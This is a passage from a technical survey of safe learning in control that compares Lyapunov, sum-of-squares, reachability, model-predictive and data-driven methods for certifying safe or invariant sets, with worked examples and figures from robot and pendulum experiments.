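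In the one-dimensional example, let $v(x) = |x|$, and assume that the controlled machine's next position changes by at most 1.5 per unit of $x$. The required fall in $v$ is then $2.5\tau$. With $\tau = 0.01$, grid points between about 0.05 and 2.45 pass the test. With $\tau = 0.1$, only those between 0.69 and 1.81 pass, and when $\tau$ exceeds 0.125, no grid points pass.

The test always fails close to the equilibrium, where $v$ is too small to fall by the required amount. The initial safe set fills this gap because the algorithm counts its states as passing from the start. The designers have to guarantee the safety of all states within 0.05 of the equilibrium with the fine grid and within 0.69 with the coarse one, so a coarser grid needs a larger initial safe set.

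A fine grid quickly becomes too large to check as the number of dimensions grows. In one dimension, 250 points cover the range from −2.5 to 2.5 with $\tau = 0.01$. Berkenkamp and colleagues measure distance by adding up the differences in all the coordinates, so the points must also be closer together in each direction when there are more dimensions. A square of the same width needs 250,000 points. Six dimensions, as for a simple drone, require about $10^{19}$ points, which would take more than 300 years to check at a billion points per second.

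The check can run offline, since the agent can keep using the last certified policy for as long as necessary. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a fine grid only where it is needed, which would reduce the number of points, but they did not test this.

### The pendulum experiments

The 2016 test used a simulated pendulum balanced upright, with a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of half a metre. The motor was too weak to bring the pendulum back upright from a tilt of more than 30 degrees. The model was linear, left out friction and used a mass 0.05 kg too low. The initial safe set contained tilts of up to 5 degrees at speeds of up to 10 degrees per second.

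The region of attraction that Berkenkamp and colleagues computed from the model alone was larger than the true one and included states from which the pendulum would fall. After 100 measurements, their algorithm certified a region that was larger than the initial set and lay inside the true region. The certified region was smaller than the true one partly because of the grid correction, and a finer grid would have enlarged it.

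The initial set in this test was not control invariant, because a pendulum tilted by 5 degrees and moving outwards at 10 degrees per second leaves it immediately, whatever the motor does. The set was safe only because the controller could bring the pendulum back from the states just outside it. The model's wrong mass and missing friction also gave its error a nonzero slope at the equilibrium, so the condition that would have guaranteed an initial safe set did not hold. Without that guarantee, the controller had to be robust enough to tolerate the error.

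In the 2017 test, the policy controlling the pendulum was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. The starting policy was optimal for a model with too low a mass and no friction, and it worked only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and still inside the true safe region. The pendulum never fell during learning.

Both tests set the width of the confidence intervals at two standard deviations, which is narrower than the theorems require. The 2016 formula for the squared width is $2B_g + 300\gamma_n \log^3(n/\delta)$, where $\gamma_n$ measures how much $n$ measurements can reveal about the error. For 100 measurements and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this formula requires a width of about 360 standard deviations, even if $\gamma_n$ is as low as 1. The 2017 paper has a tighter formula, but it still requires more than two. With a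 width of two standard deviations, the check is reliable at each state separately, but the safety guarantee needs it to be reliable at all states together.

### Sums of squares

A *sum-of-squares* program replaces the grid with algebra. An expression made up of squares can never be negative, so one identity can cover infinitely many states. In the one-dimensional example, let $v(x) = x^2$ and write $e$ for the error. The fall in $v$ over one step is

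$$x^2 - (0.5x + e)^2 = (0.5x - e)^2 + 2\,(0.04x^4 - e^2) + 0.08x^2\,(6.25 - x^2)$$

Multiplying out both sides confirms the identity. The first term on the right is a square, the second is nonnegative because the error is at most $0.2x^2$, and the third is nonnegative while $|x|$ is at most 2.5. So $v$ never rises in that region, and it falls wherever $|x|$ is below 2.5, except at the equilibrium. This argument gives the same limit as before, but it needs no grid or Lipschitz correction and leaves no gap near the equilibrium.

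Devonport, Yin and Arcak (2020), in *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels*, use a computer to find such identities. The known part of the dynamics must be a polynomial. For the unknown part, they choose a Gaussian process whose mean and variance are also polynomials, so the error bounds can be handled with the same algebra.

The program searches for the Lyapunov function and the controller together, so the designers don't need to supply a safe policy. The combined problem is non-convex, so a solver may not find the best solution. Devonport and colleagues therefore alternate between two easier problems. They fix the Lyapunov function and look for the controller and the largest level set, then fix the controller and level set and improve the Lyapunov function. The first Lyapunov function comes from a simple controller for the linearised model.

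They tested the method on a simulated pendulum adapted from the 2016 experiment, with the same 30-degree limit. Using only the model and the assumed error bounds, the program certified that its controller could recover from rest at tilts of up to about 4.5 degrees, almost as large as the 5 degrees the 2016 paper had to assume. The pendulum then made one exploratory run from a tilt of 3 degrees. A separate exploration policy steered it towards states with little data, using only actions that would not raise the Lyapunov function at either end of the error bounds. With the data from this run, the program found a new controller that could recover from 16.5 degrees.

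The designers still need to know an equilibrium and bounds on the model's error beforehand. In the pendulum test, they set the sizes of the linear, quadratic and cubic parts of the error by hand and assumed that the linear model was accurate near the equilibrium. If these bounds are right, the region is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The unknown dynamics must also be close to a polynomial, which rules out sudden changes such as a foot hitting the ground. Larger systems also need larger programs. Writing a polynomial of degree 8 as a sum of squares requires finding a matrix with 70 rows for 4 variables and 1,820 rows for 12. The matrix grows much more slowly than a fine grid, but it still becomes a burden. A failed search doesn't prove that a region is unsafe, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares.

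### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Some systems have no equilibrium to start from, such as a plane in flight, which has to keep moving. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* instead finds the states from which some controller can avoid failure, even under the worst possible disturbance. The method is named after the equation that describes these states in continuous time.

Let $l(x)$ be the distance to the nearest failure, with a negative sign for states that have already failed. The value of a state is the smallest distance that the system will ever have if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst:

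$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, l(x),\ \max_u \min_e V(x') \,\Big\}$$

Here $x'$ is the next state, which depends on the action $u$ and the disturbance $e$. The safe set contains all states with $V(x) \ge 0$.

In the one-dimensional example, let the constraint be $|x| \le 10$. The best action is $u = -1.5x$, which leaves only the error, so the next state is at most $0.2x^2$ from the origin. The computation starts with the whole constraint set and removes the states that could leave it in one step, those with $|x| > 7.07$. It then removes the states that could leave this smaller set, those with $|x| > 5.95$. The next limits are 5.45 and 5.22, and they approach 5.

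The resulting bound of 5 is twice the 2.5 found for the original controller, because reachability analysis finds the best possible controller instead of checking a given one. A Lyapunov argument for $u = -1.5x$ would also give 5. Reachability analysis starts with a set that is too large and shrinks it, so stopping early leaves the set too large. For example, the states within 5.45 are certain to be safe for only three steps.

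The designers need the constraint, a model, and a bound on the disturbance at every state. They don't need a safe policy or a Lyapunov function, because the computation produces both the safe set and a policy for staying in it. Akametalu and colleagues applied the method to safe learning in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2014). Berkenkamp and colleagues describe that work as learning the dynamics with a Gaussian process and using reachability to compute robust invariant sets. Fisac and colleagues published a general framework for learning robots in 2018.

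The main limit is again the number of dimensions, since the standard computation also uses a grid. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (Shih, Meier and Rai) reports that one computation for a four-dimensional system took three days and that exact computation is intractable above five dimensions.

Shih and colleagues avoid the grid by training a safety policy with reinforcement learning. They assume that only a few physical parameters, such as a robot's mass, are unknown. The policy takes the state and the estimated parameters as inputs. At each step, the robot simulates this policy from its current state under every plausible set of parameters. If it stays farther than a threshold distance from obstacles in every simulation, the robot may take any action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over. The robot also uses data from every step to update its estimates.

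In one example, a car drives at a constant speed and can only steer. It turns by at most one radian per second, so at 2 m/s its tightest circle has a radius of 2 metres. With a fixed model that put the speed at 1.8 m/s, and so the radius at 1.8 metres, the car turned too late and hit an obstacle. The new method began with a range of possible speeds, from 1.2 to 2.4 m/s, and narrowed it as the car drove. The car avoided the obstacle and reached its goal. A version that never narrowed the range was also safe, but the car turned away so early that it missed the goal.

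Shih and colleagues prove that the estimated value of a state is never higher than its true value if there are finitely many possible parameters and the true ones are among them. No policy they simulate can do better than the best one, so a poor policy only makes the estimate too cautious. The proof covers only a fixed number of steps ahead. It also applies to the robot's current state, not the state that its next free action leads to, so the threshold has to be high enough to allow for one bad action. If the parameters can take any value in a range, the method checks only a sample of them and the guarantee no longer holds.

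The next table shows how often simulated robots avoided the obstacle in 200 trials from difficult starting positions, under the larger of two uncertainty levels. The comparison method used a fixed, inaccurate model.

| System | State dimensions | Fixed model | Updated safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link arm | 4 | 85% | 99.5% |
| Three-link arm | 6 | 27.5% | 39.5% |
| Three-link arm with damping | 6 | 64.5% | 87% |
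| Quadrotor | 8 | 85% | 95% |

From random starting positions, the two methods did about equally well, since the robots rarely came close to danger. The updates took a quarter of a second or less per step, even in eight dimensions. But the undamped three-link arm still hit the obstacle in about 60 per cent of the difficult trials, although every trial started from a state the researchers considered safe. Shih and colleagues found it easier to train a good safety policy when the arm had damping. The method can handle more dimensions than an exact computation, but for these robots it produces an estimate rather than a certificate.

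### Terminal sets in model predictive control

*Model predictive control* plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, and plans again from the new state. Designers require every plan to end in a *terminal set*, a small region with a known policy that keeps the system inside, so that no plan ends where a crash is unavoidable. The initial safe set of Prajapat and colleagues serves as the terminal set.

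The agent then always has a safe plan. After it takes the first step of a plan, the remaining steps still lead to the terminal set, and adding one step of the terminal policy restores the plan's full length. New data can only rule out models, so a plan that was safe under every plausible model is also safe under those that remain.

The agent can use a region much larger than the terminal set. In the one-dimensional example, let the terminal set be $|x| \le 1$. With the action $u = -1.5x$, the machine is certain to return to this set in one step from any distance up to $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The maximum distance grows to 3.34 with two steps, 4.09 with three and 4.52 with four. It approaches 5, the same value that reachability approaches from above, but here the designers can stop after any number of steps and still have a safe set.

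These figures assume that the controller measures the machine's position before each action. If it had to fix all its actions in advance, it could guarantee a return only from within 2.24, however many steps it planned, because the machine's dynamics increase any uncertainty about its position by 50% at each step.

#### How the algorithm learns

As the first section described, Prajapat and colleagues choose plans that return to the safe set under every plausible model and reach an informative state under at least one. The real system may miss that state, so the plan has to aim for more uncertainty than the agent needs. If a useful measurement is one with an uncertainty of at least $\epsilon_c$, the plan must aim for an uncertainty of

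$$\epsilon_d = \epsilon_c + L_w \sum_{k=0}^{H_c-1}(L + L_w)^k\,(\epsilon_c + \tilde\eta)$$

Here $H_c$ is the length of the plan, $\tilde\eta$ is the largest possible disturbance, $L$ limits how fast the next state changes with the current one, and $L_w$ limits how fast the uncertainty changes. The sum accounts for how far the real path can drift from the planned one. Every plan that meets this target is guaranteed to produce at least one useful measurement. When no safe plan can meet it, exploration is complete.

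The formula also shows that the method is limited when $L + L_w$ is large. In a 20-step plan with $L_w = 0.1$ and disturbances of up to 0.001, the disturbances add less than 0.001 to the target if $L + L_w$ is 0.9, but about 0.66 if it is 1.5. In the second case, the agent may have to stop exploring while its model is still poor. Long plans reach further from the terminal set, but in an unstable system they make this problem worse.

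Exploring everything is wasteful if the agent has only one task, so SageDynX, the practical algorithm of Prajapat and colleagues, compares two plans. The optimistic plan has the highest reward under any plausible model, and the pessimistic plan has the highest reward that the agent can guarantee. If the two rewards are close, the agent stops exploring and uses the pessimistic plan. If not, it collects more data, preferably near the optimistic path. It can replan after each useful measurement without first returning to the terminal set.

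With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent satisfies the constraints at all times and, after finitely many rounds, has a policy whose reward is close to that of the best policy over a single planning horizon, rather than over the agent's whole life. High accuracy can require a lot of data. Prajapat and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of measurements that any algorithm with the same guarantee needs. For a system with six state variables and a common type of Gaussian process (a Matérn kernel with smoothness 2.5), halving the tolerance multiplies this bound by about 21.

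#### Tests on a drone and a car

Simulated tests of SageDynX used a drone with six state variables and a car with four. The drone had to follow a heart-shaped path despite unknown aerodynamic effects, and the car had to follow a reference path without leaving the track. One comparison method never updated its model. Another explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before trying to follow the path. The score was the distance, summed over time, between the agent's position and that of an agent that knew the dynamics exactly. In both tasks, SageDynX's total was about a tenth of the other methods' totals. Computing a control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough for real driving.

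These tests do not fully match the theory. The algorithm cannot simulate every plausible model, so it simulates a random sample. The theory requires an extra margin from the constraints to cover the models the sample missed. Prajapat and colleagues left out this margin and instead adjusted the number of samples until the constraints held. They also planned fixed sequences of actions, which is more cautious than the theory requires, as the one-dimensional example showed.

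To find a terminal set, Prajapat and colleagues suggest sampling models from the plausible set and looking for one Lyapunov function that works for all of them near an equilibrium, as in the method at the start of this section. In an additional test with a pendulum, they built the first model from 27 measurements spread evenly over the permitted angles, speeds and accelerations. Collecting these measurements is harmless in simulation, but doing so on a real pendulum would first require a safe way to reach those states.

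## How can a safe set be certified from sampled transitions?

A *transition* is one recorded step of a system, consisting of a state, the action taken there and the next state. The methods in the previous section use transitions to correct a model. Designers can also use them directly, without a model, to show that a set is invariant. In all the methods below, the dynamics are unknown and the constraint is known.

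A finite sample of transitions leaves infinitely many states untested, so designers need a reason to believe that the untested states behave like the tested ones. If they know a Lipschitz constant and have enough data, they can prove that no state in the set leads outside it. Otherwise, they can treat the transitions as a random sample and conclude that most states in the set are safe for one step.

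### Certificates that cover every state

Suppose a machine's position must stay between −1 and 1. Its controller is fixed, and the designers know that two positions a distance $d$ apart lead to next positions at most $1.5d$ apart. They have recorded two transitions, from 0.5 to 0.25 and from −0.5 to −0.25. Every position between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the first starting point, so its next position is within 0.75 of 0.25, or between −0.5 and 1. Similarly, every position between −1 and 0 leads to one between −1 and 0.5. The two transitions therefore prove that a machine that starts between −1 and 1 never leaves that range.

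If the Lipschitz constant were 2, the first range would extend to 1.25 and the proof would fail. The designers would need more closely spaced data, such as transitions from −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75.

Strong, Kashani and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing provably invariant sets via stochastically sampled data*, turn this argument into an algorithm that works with any existing collection of transitions. It starts with the whole constraint set as its candidate and divides it into squares, or cubes in higher dimensions. For each square it finds the nearest recorded state. If $r$ is the half-width of the square plus the distance to that state, every state in the square must move to within $Lr$ of the recorded next state. The algorithm then does one of three things:

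- If that whole region lies inside the candidate set, it keeps the square.
- If the whole region lies outside, it removes the square.
- If the region lies partly inside, it splits the square and checks the pieces, or removes the square if it has reached a minimum size.

Removing one square can make another fail, so the algorithm repeats the checks until nothing changes. The remaining squares are certain to form an invariant set as long as the Lipschitz constant is large enough, the dynamics are deterministic and the data contain no noise. Poorly placed samples can only make the set smaller or leave it empty.

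Strong and colleagues tested the algorithm on two systems with two state variables each. The first was linear with a Lipschitz constant of 0.82, and the algorithm usually found a set with a few hundred transitions or fewer. The second was nonlinear with a constant of 5.7, so the region that a square might move to was almost six times as wide as the one the data covered, and the algorithm needed thousands of transitions. With 10,000 random transitions, its largest set covered 82 per cent of the constraint set. An earlier algorithm that chose where to sample covered 87 per cent with 2,178.

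The number of transitions needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Strong and colleagues give a formula for how many random transitions are enough to find a set with probability $1-\delta$, if the system contracts strongly enough. For a constraint set two units wide in every direction, a minimum half-width of 0.1 and a 95 per cent chance of success, the formula gives about 3,600 transitions in two dimensions and 1.3 billion in six. It assumes the worst case, in which the algorithm has to divide the whole constraint set into the smallest squares, so fewer may be enough in practice. Splitting a square produces $2^n$ pieces in $n$ dimensions, so the algorithm also needs a lot of computation when $n$ is large.

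### What 1,375 successes prove

A statistical test needs far less data. Suppose the designers have chosen a set and a controller in advance. They draw $N$ states independently and at random from the set, run the system for one step from each, and find that it stays inside every time. If more than a share $\epsilon$ of the states led outside, the chance of missing all of them would be less than $(1-\epsilon)^N$. To keep this chance below $\beta$, the designers need

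$$N \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}$$

For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta$ equal to one in a million, this gives 1,375 samples. The designers can then be 99.9999 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of the states fail. The number of samples does not depend on the dimension of the state space, and the test needs no Lipschitz constant. Doubling the samples to 2,750 lowers $\beta$ to one in a trillion. Reducing the limit on failing states to 0.1 per cent takes many more, about 13,800 at the original $\beta$.

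However, this does not show that the set is invariant. If the system had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaving it at each step, its chance of leaving within 100 steps would be $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent.

Real steps are not independent, so the risk of failure over many steps can be much higher than independence would suggest. For example, suppose a conveyor belt 100 metres long moves a box one centimetre per step. The box falls off at the next step only if it is on the last centimetre, which is one ten-thousandth of the belt. A test of 1,375 random positions would miss that centimetre 87 per cent of the time. The designers would then correctly conclude that at most 1 per cent of positions fail at the next step, even though the belt eventually carries every box off the end.

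If the belt instead carried boxes towards the middle from both ends, a box that survived its first step would be safe forever. The test cannot distinguish these cases because it covers only a state drawn at random from the set, not the states the system moves to afterwards.

The designers must also choose the set before they look at the data. Suppose 10 per cent of the states in a set fail, so about 138 of 1,375 samples fail. The designers could cut a tiny hole around each failing sample. The new set would contain none of the failing samples, but almost 10 per cent of it would still fail. To avoid this, they can test the new set on fresh samples or use a bound that accounts for how they chose it.

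### Recording whole runs

Longer recordings can rule out a slow drift like that of the conveyor belt. In *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems*, Wang and Jungers (2019) record long runs of a system from $N$ random states in the constraint set. The system has no control input, or a fixed controller, and they assume it is stable, so it eventually settles at an equilibrium. They find the latest step $t^*$ at which any run first leaves the constraint set. Their safe set contains every state from which the system stays within the constraints for $t^*$ steps.

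With 1,375 runs, they can be 99.9999 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the constraint set belongs to this safe set but leads to a violation later. The proof concerns the states that leave late:

1. The share of states that have not yet left but will do so later falls over time. Consider the last step at which this share is still at least 1 per cent.
2. Each random run has at least a 1 per cent chance of starting from one of these states.
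3. If even one run does, $t^*$ is later than that step, and by then the remaining share is below 1 per cent.
4. The chance that all the runs miss these states is at most $0.99^{1375}$, or about one in a million.

This guarantee covers all future steps, unlike that of the single-step test. Wang and Jungers also analyse a simpler rule that stops at the first step where no run leaves. The proof for that rule requires 1,833 runs because it must account for the many steps at which the rule might stop too early. Its guarantee is also weaker, since it limits only the share of states that leave the set at the next step.

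The 1 per cent is a share of the constraint set, so if the safe set fills a tenth of that set, up to 10 per cent of the safe set could be unsafe.

Runs must be finite, so the algorithm counts a run as safe if it stays inside for a long time and returns close to states it has already visited. Checking whether a new state belongs to the set also requires running the system from that state for $t^*$ steps. Wang and Jungers therefore use a larger number of shorter runs to approximate the set's boundary from inside and outside, again with a statistical guarantee.

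### Fitting a set to the data

Instead of testing a set chosen in advance, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, let a computer choose it. They describe the set with a *barrier function* $h$, which is negative everywhere outside the constraint set. The safe set contains the states with $h(x) \ge 0$. If every state has an action $u$ with

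$$h(f(x,u)) \ge \gamma\, h(x)$$

for some fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the set is control invariant, because a state with a nonnegative value can always move to another.

In the experiments, $h$ is a polynomial with unknown coefficients inside the constraint set. The condition is linear in these coefficients, so each recorded transition gives one linear inequality. One linear program finds coefficients that satisfy all the inequalities, if any exist, and a second is meant to make the safe set as large as possible.

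Choosing the action is complicated because the best action depends on the barrier function, which the program has not yet found. Wu and colleagues replace the best action's value with a weighted average over a list of possible actions, which is cautious because the average is never higher than the best value. They begin with equal weights, solve the program, move most of the weight to the actions with the highest values, and solve it again. In a test with two state variables and nine possible actions, the set grew from 8 to 69 per cent of the constraint set. Moving all the weight to the best action each time gave only 55 per cent.

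The computer chooses the set after seeing the data, so the formula that gave 1,375 no longer applies. Wu and colleagues use a result from *scenario optimization*, which studies how well a solution fitted to sampled constraints satisfies the constraints that nobody sampled. With $m$ adjustable coefficients, the number of sampled states must be at least

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\alpha}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + m + 1\right)$$

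Here $\alpha$ is the permitted share of failing states, measured over the whole constraint set, and $\beta$ is the chance that the conclusion is wrong. For a polynomial of degree 12 in two variables, which has 91 coefficients, the formula requires about 21,000 states when $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 10^{-6}$. This is fifteen times as many as for a fixed set.

The experiments used a much smaller $\beta$ of $10^{-20}$, which raised the number of samples needed to 27,611. Designers could also fit a set to some of the data and test it on fresh samples. At the same $\beta$, about 4,600 fresh samples without a failure would be enough, but designers would have to start again after a single failure.

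The largest test had twelve state variables. The set covered 79 per cent of the constraint set, and at least 98.7 per cent of the states in it were guaranteed to have an action that keeps the system inside for one step. It took 12 seconds to compute and again used 27,611 sampled states. The formula depends on the number of coefficients in the polynomial and, as Wu and colleagues point out, not on the number of dimensions. They had reduced the polynomial's degree to 2, which gives 91 coefficients in twelve variables. A polynomial of degree 12 would have 2.7 million, and the number of states required by the formula would rise to about 540 million.

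A test on an oscillator with no control input shows how much $\alpha$ matters. Wu and colleagues simulated a million starting states for 500 steps each and estimated from these that the largest invariant set covers 59 per cent of the constraint set.

| Permitted share $\alpha$ | Sampled states | Size of the computed set | Guaranteed to stay inside for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 921 | 66% | 55% of its states |
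| 0.1 | 2,762 | 62% | 84% |
| 0.05 | 5,523 | 56% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 27,611 | 54% | 98% |

The first two sets are larger than the largest invariant set, so they must contain states from which the system eventually leaves. The guarantee still holds because it allows many failing states. The set in the last row lies entirely inside the largest invariant set.

Wu and colleagues write that the one-step guarantee can be applied again at each step while the system remains in the set. The conveyor belt example shows the limit of this, because the guarantee is for a state drawn uniformly from the set, but the dynamics determine the state after the first step. The guarantee also shows only that a suitable action exists. To find that action in a new state, the agent would have to know where each action leads.

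### Approximating the largest safe set from outside

*Computing controlled invariant sets from data using convex optimization* (Korda, 2020) estimates the largest control invariant set, which contains every state from which some sequence of actions satisfies the constraint forever. The method assigns each state a value $v^\star$, the total penalty the system accumulates from that state under the best actions. Whenever the system leaves the constraint set, the calculation adds a penalty equal to its distance from the set, capped at 1, and moves it back to the nearest permitted point. Penalties are discounted by a factor of $\alpha$ per step. The value $v^\star$ is zero if the state is in the largest invariant set and positive if it is not.

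For example, suppose a system with no control moves from position $x$ to $2x^2$ at each step, and the constraint is $|x| \le 1$. From any position up to 0.5 the system stays inside forever, and from any position beyond 0.5 it eventually leaves. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the penalty at 0.9 is 0.87, because the system leaves at the first step. At 0.51 it leaves at the sixth step, and the penalty is about 0.0003.

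The method approximates $v^\star$ with a linear program. A function $v$ never exceeds $v^\star$ if, for every state and action, $v(x)$ is at most the cost of the next step plus $\alpha$ times the value of $v$ after it. The method finds the highest function in a chosen class, such as polynomials of a given degree, while enforcing this condition only at the recorded transitions. The estimated set contains the states where this function is zero or less.

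Because the function lies below the true penalty, the estimated set tends to be too large. The position 0.51 could easily end up in it, since a tiny underestimate would push its estimated penalty below zero. Korda's set is therefore unsuitable as an initial safe set and more useful for ruling states out, because if the condition holds everywhere, no state outside the estimate is safe. With limited data, the condition can fail between the samples, and the estimate may then miss some safe states. A Lipschitz constant for the dynamics lets us enlarge the estimate enough to guarantee that it contains every safe state. Korda also notes that earlier work approximated such sets from inside by applying the same idea to the unsafe states.

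The data do not have to include the actions. The condition must hold for every action, so each transition gives a valid inequality whichever action caused it. This helps if an old log recorded only positions, but an agent cannot use the result to choose an action.

In a test with two state variables, Korda used 30,000 transitions and polynomials of degree 10 and 18. The results were very similar to those of a method that is given the dynamics, except where one of the methods had numerical problems. Other examples had up to ten state variables. The number of transitions the theory requires grows roughly as $\epsilon^{-n}$, where $\epsilon$ is the accuracy and $n$ is the number of state variables plus any control variables. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies this requirement by 4 when $n$ is 2 and by about 1,000 when $n$ is 10. Korda conjectures that no method can avoid exponential growth in $n$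 for systems this general. Wu and colleagues avoid it by giving a weaker guarantee, which covers a single step from most states.

### Probabilistic controlled invariant sets

If the dynamics are random, the system may have some chance of leaving any set small enough to be useful. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore look for a *probabilistic controlled invariant set*. From every state in such a set, some policy keeps the system inside for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. Because this holds for every state, the agent can start a new $N$-step policy with the same guarantee if the system is still inside after $N$ steps. With $N = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the chance of staying inside for 1,000 steps is at least $0.99^{10}$, or about 90 per cent.

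They assume a *linear Markov decision process*, in which the probability of moving to any region $A$ is

$$P(A \mid x,u) = \phi_1(x,u)\,\nu_1(A) + \dots + \phi_d(x,u)\,\nu_d(A)$$

The designers know the $d$ features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, which describe the state and action, but not the quantities $\nu_1, \dots, \nu_d$, which describe where the system goes next. Even when the dynamics are highly nonlinear, the expected value of any function of the next state is a weighted sum of the known features, so the agent can estimate it by linear regression.

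#### The calculation

The algorithm starts with the whole constraint set as its candidate $\Omega$ and works backwards from the last step:

1. Give each state a value $p_N(x)$ of 1 if it is in $\Omega$ and 0 if it is not.
2. To get the values for step $j$, look up $p_{j+1}$ at the next state of each recorded transition. Fit these numbers to the features by regression:
$$\hat\theta_j = V_j^{-1}\sum_t \phi_t\, p_{j+1}(x_t'), \qquad V_j = I + \sum_t \phi_t\phi_t^\top$$
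3. Subtract an allowance for uncertainty, which is small for states and actions that resemble those in the data:
$$\ell_j(x,u) = \hat\theta_j^\top\phi(x,u) - \beta_j\sqrt{\phi(x,u)^\top V_j^{-1}\phi(x,u)}$$
4. For each state in $\Omega$, let $p_j(x)$ be the highest $\ell_j(x,u)$ that any action achieves, limited to the range from 0 to 1. States outside $\Omega$ get 0. Return to step 2 for the step before.
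5. When $p_0$ is ready, keep the states where it is at least $1-\epsilon$. If this removes any states, use the smaller set as the new $\Omega$ and start again. Stop when nothing changes.

Suppose there are only a few states and actions, each with its own feature. The data contain 9,999 tries of each action, and the system stayed in the set every time. The regression estimates the probability of staying in the set for the last step as 0.9999. If $\beta_j$ is 3, the allowance is $3/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.03$, which lowers the certified probability to 0.970. Each earlier step subtracts about another 0.03, so the certified probability is 0.940 for two steps, 0.910 for three and 0.880 for four. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the algorithm can certify the set for three steps but not for four, although the system never left it in the data. A longer horizon therefore needs more data for every action.

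For continuous states, the algorithm calculates these values on a grid and subtracts a further correction of $dL_\phi\delta_x$, where $L_\phi$ is the Lipschitz constant of the features and $\delta_x$ is the largest distance from a state to the nearest grid point.

#### Conditions on the guarantee

The proof requires an independent set of transitions for each of the $N$ steps. The values for step $j$ depend on the data for all later steps, so reusing that data for step $j$ could repeat the same errors.

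The guarantee also applies only to a set fixed in advance. The search in step 5 uses the data to choose the set, so its result is only a candidate. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore collect new data, run steps 1 to 4 once on the candidate, and accept it if every state still passes. The chance of accepting a set that is not invariant in the required sense is then at most $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the chosen confidence. This bound covers only one test. If the agent enlarges its set twenty times with $\eta = 0.99$ and fresh data each time, the chance of at least one mistake could be as high as 20 per cent.

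The agent can use an accepted set as a *shield*, which replaces any action the learning algorithm proposes that is not on the list of certified actions. When $N$ is larger than one, the agent cannot choose freely from the lists at every step, because an action is certified if a good enough continuation exists, and the agent has to follow such a continuation to get the promised probability.

#### The test

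Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a version of the standard MountainCar problem, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The state is the car's position and speed, and both have limits. They used 108 features and a grid of 6,000 points, and ran the learning algorithms DQN and SARSA 30 times each with and without the shield.

| | No unsafe step in training | Reached the goal |
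|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 of 30 runs | 23 of 30 |
| DQN with shield | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA with shield | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The shield prevented every violation, but SARSA reached the goal slightly less often with it, perhaps because the car needs to build up speed and the shield limits how close it can get to the edge of the set. By the formula that gave 1,375, thirty safe runs are only enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one run in ten would be unsafe.

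The test also does not confirm the theorem. Hashimoto and colleagues set the uncertainty allowance with a tuning parameter instead of the theoretical value. On their grid, the correction $dL_\phi\delta_x$ is about 68, or about 11 after rescaling the features to the size the theorem requires. This correction is subtracted from a probability, which is at most 1, so the theorem could not certify any state. The car's dynamics are also deterministic, and a deterministic system with infinitely many possible next states cannot be exactly linear in a finite number of features. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the linear model as a compromise and do not claim that it is exact for real systems.

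### Who collected the transitions?

All these methods start from existing data, which may have been dangerous to collect. The next table shows what each method requires.

| | How the data arise | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and colleagues | One step from each of many states, in the tests spread over the whole constraint set | All future steps, from every state in the set |
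| Wang and Jungers | Long runs from random states, including runs that break the constraint | All future steps, from most states |
| Wu and colleagues | One step from random states, with every listed action | One step, from most states |
| Korda | One step from random states, with random actions | Which states cannot be safe |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Runs under the shield, then fresh runs under a fixed policy | $N$ steps with probability $1-\epsilon$, from every state |

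The first four methods suit a simulator, or a machine that the designers can place in any state and risk damaging. These methods can produce many failures. If 59 per cent of the constraint set is invariant, as in the oscillator test, about 560 of Wang and Jungers' 1,375 runs would end in a violation. These failures are part of the method because the runs that leave the constraint set determine $t^*$.

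Wu and colleagues reduce the problem slightly by giving every state outside the constraint set the same barrier value, so designers need to know only whether an action leads outside, not which state it reaches. Designers must still find this out by trying the action or predicting its result, although Wu and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid entering the unsafe region.

Hashimoto and colleagues assume an initial safe set. For each state in this set, the designers must know actions that keep the system in the set at the next step with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The agent needs this set to collect its first data safely. The method calculates the larger set without it, by starting from the whole constraint set and shrinking it.

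The fresh data for the acceptance test are harder to collect safely. Hashimoto and colleagues require a policy for these runs that does not depend on the current shield or on anything the agent has learned, because their simple independence argument relies on this. They give no safety guarantee for the runs. The designers could use the original seed and its known actions, which they fixed before learning began, but the car would stay mostly inside the seed and the test would have little data about the new states it is supposed to check. A more careful proof might allow the current shield during these runs, since the set under test is already fixed when they begin.

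Using existing logs, whether from an earlier controller or from human operators, avoids the risk of collecting new data, but these logs rarely meet the conditions of the statistical tests. Consecutive readings from one drive are not independent, so 1,375 of them may contain no more information than a few dozen random samples. The readings also come mainly from the states that the driver preferred. If the driver never exceeded 5 m/s, the log provides almost no evidence about braking from 9 m/s, even if the set contains both speeds.

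Missing failures are even more serious. A robot that falls down a shaft may never transmit its last transition, and an engineer may delete a run that ended in a crash because the data look corrupted. The record then contains no failures, however dangerous the system is, and applying the formula that requires 1,375 successes will not reveal the omission.

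## Can safe demonstrations supply the set?

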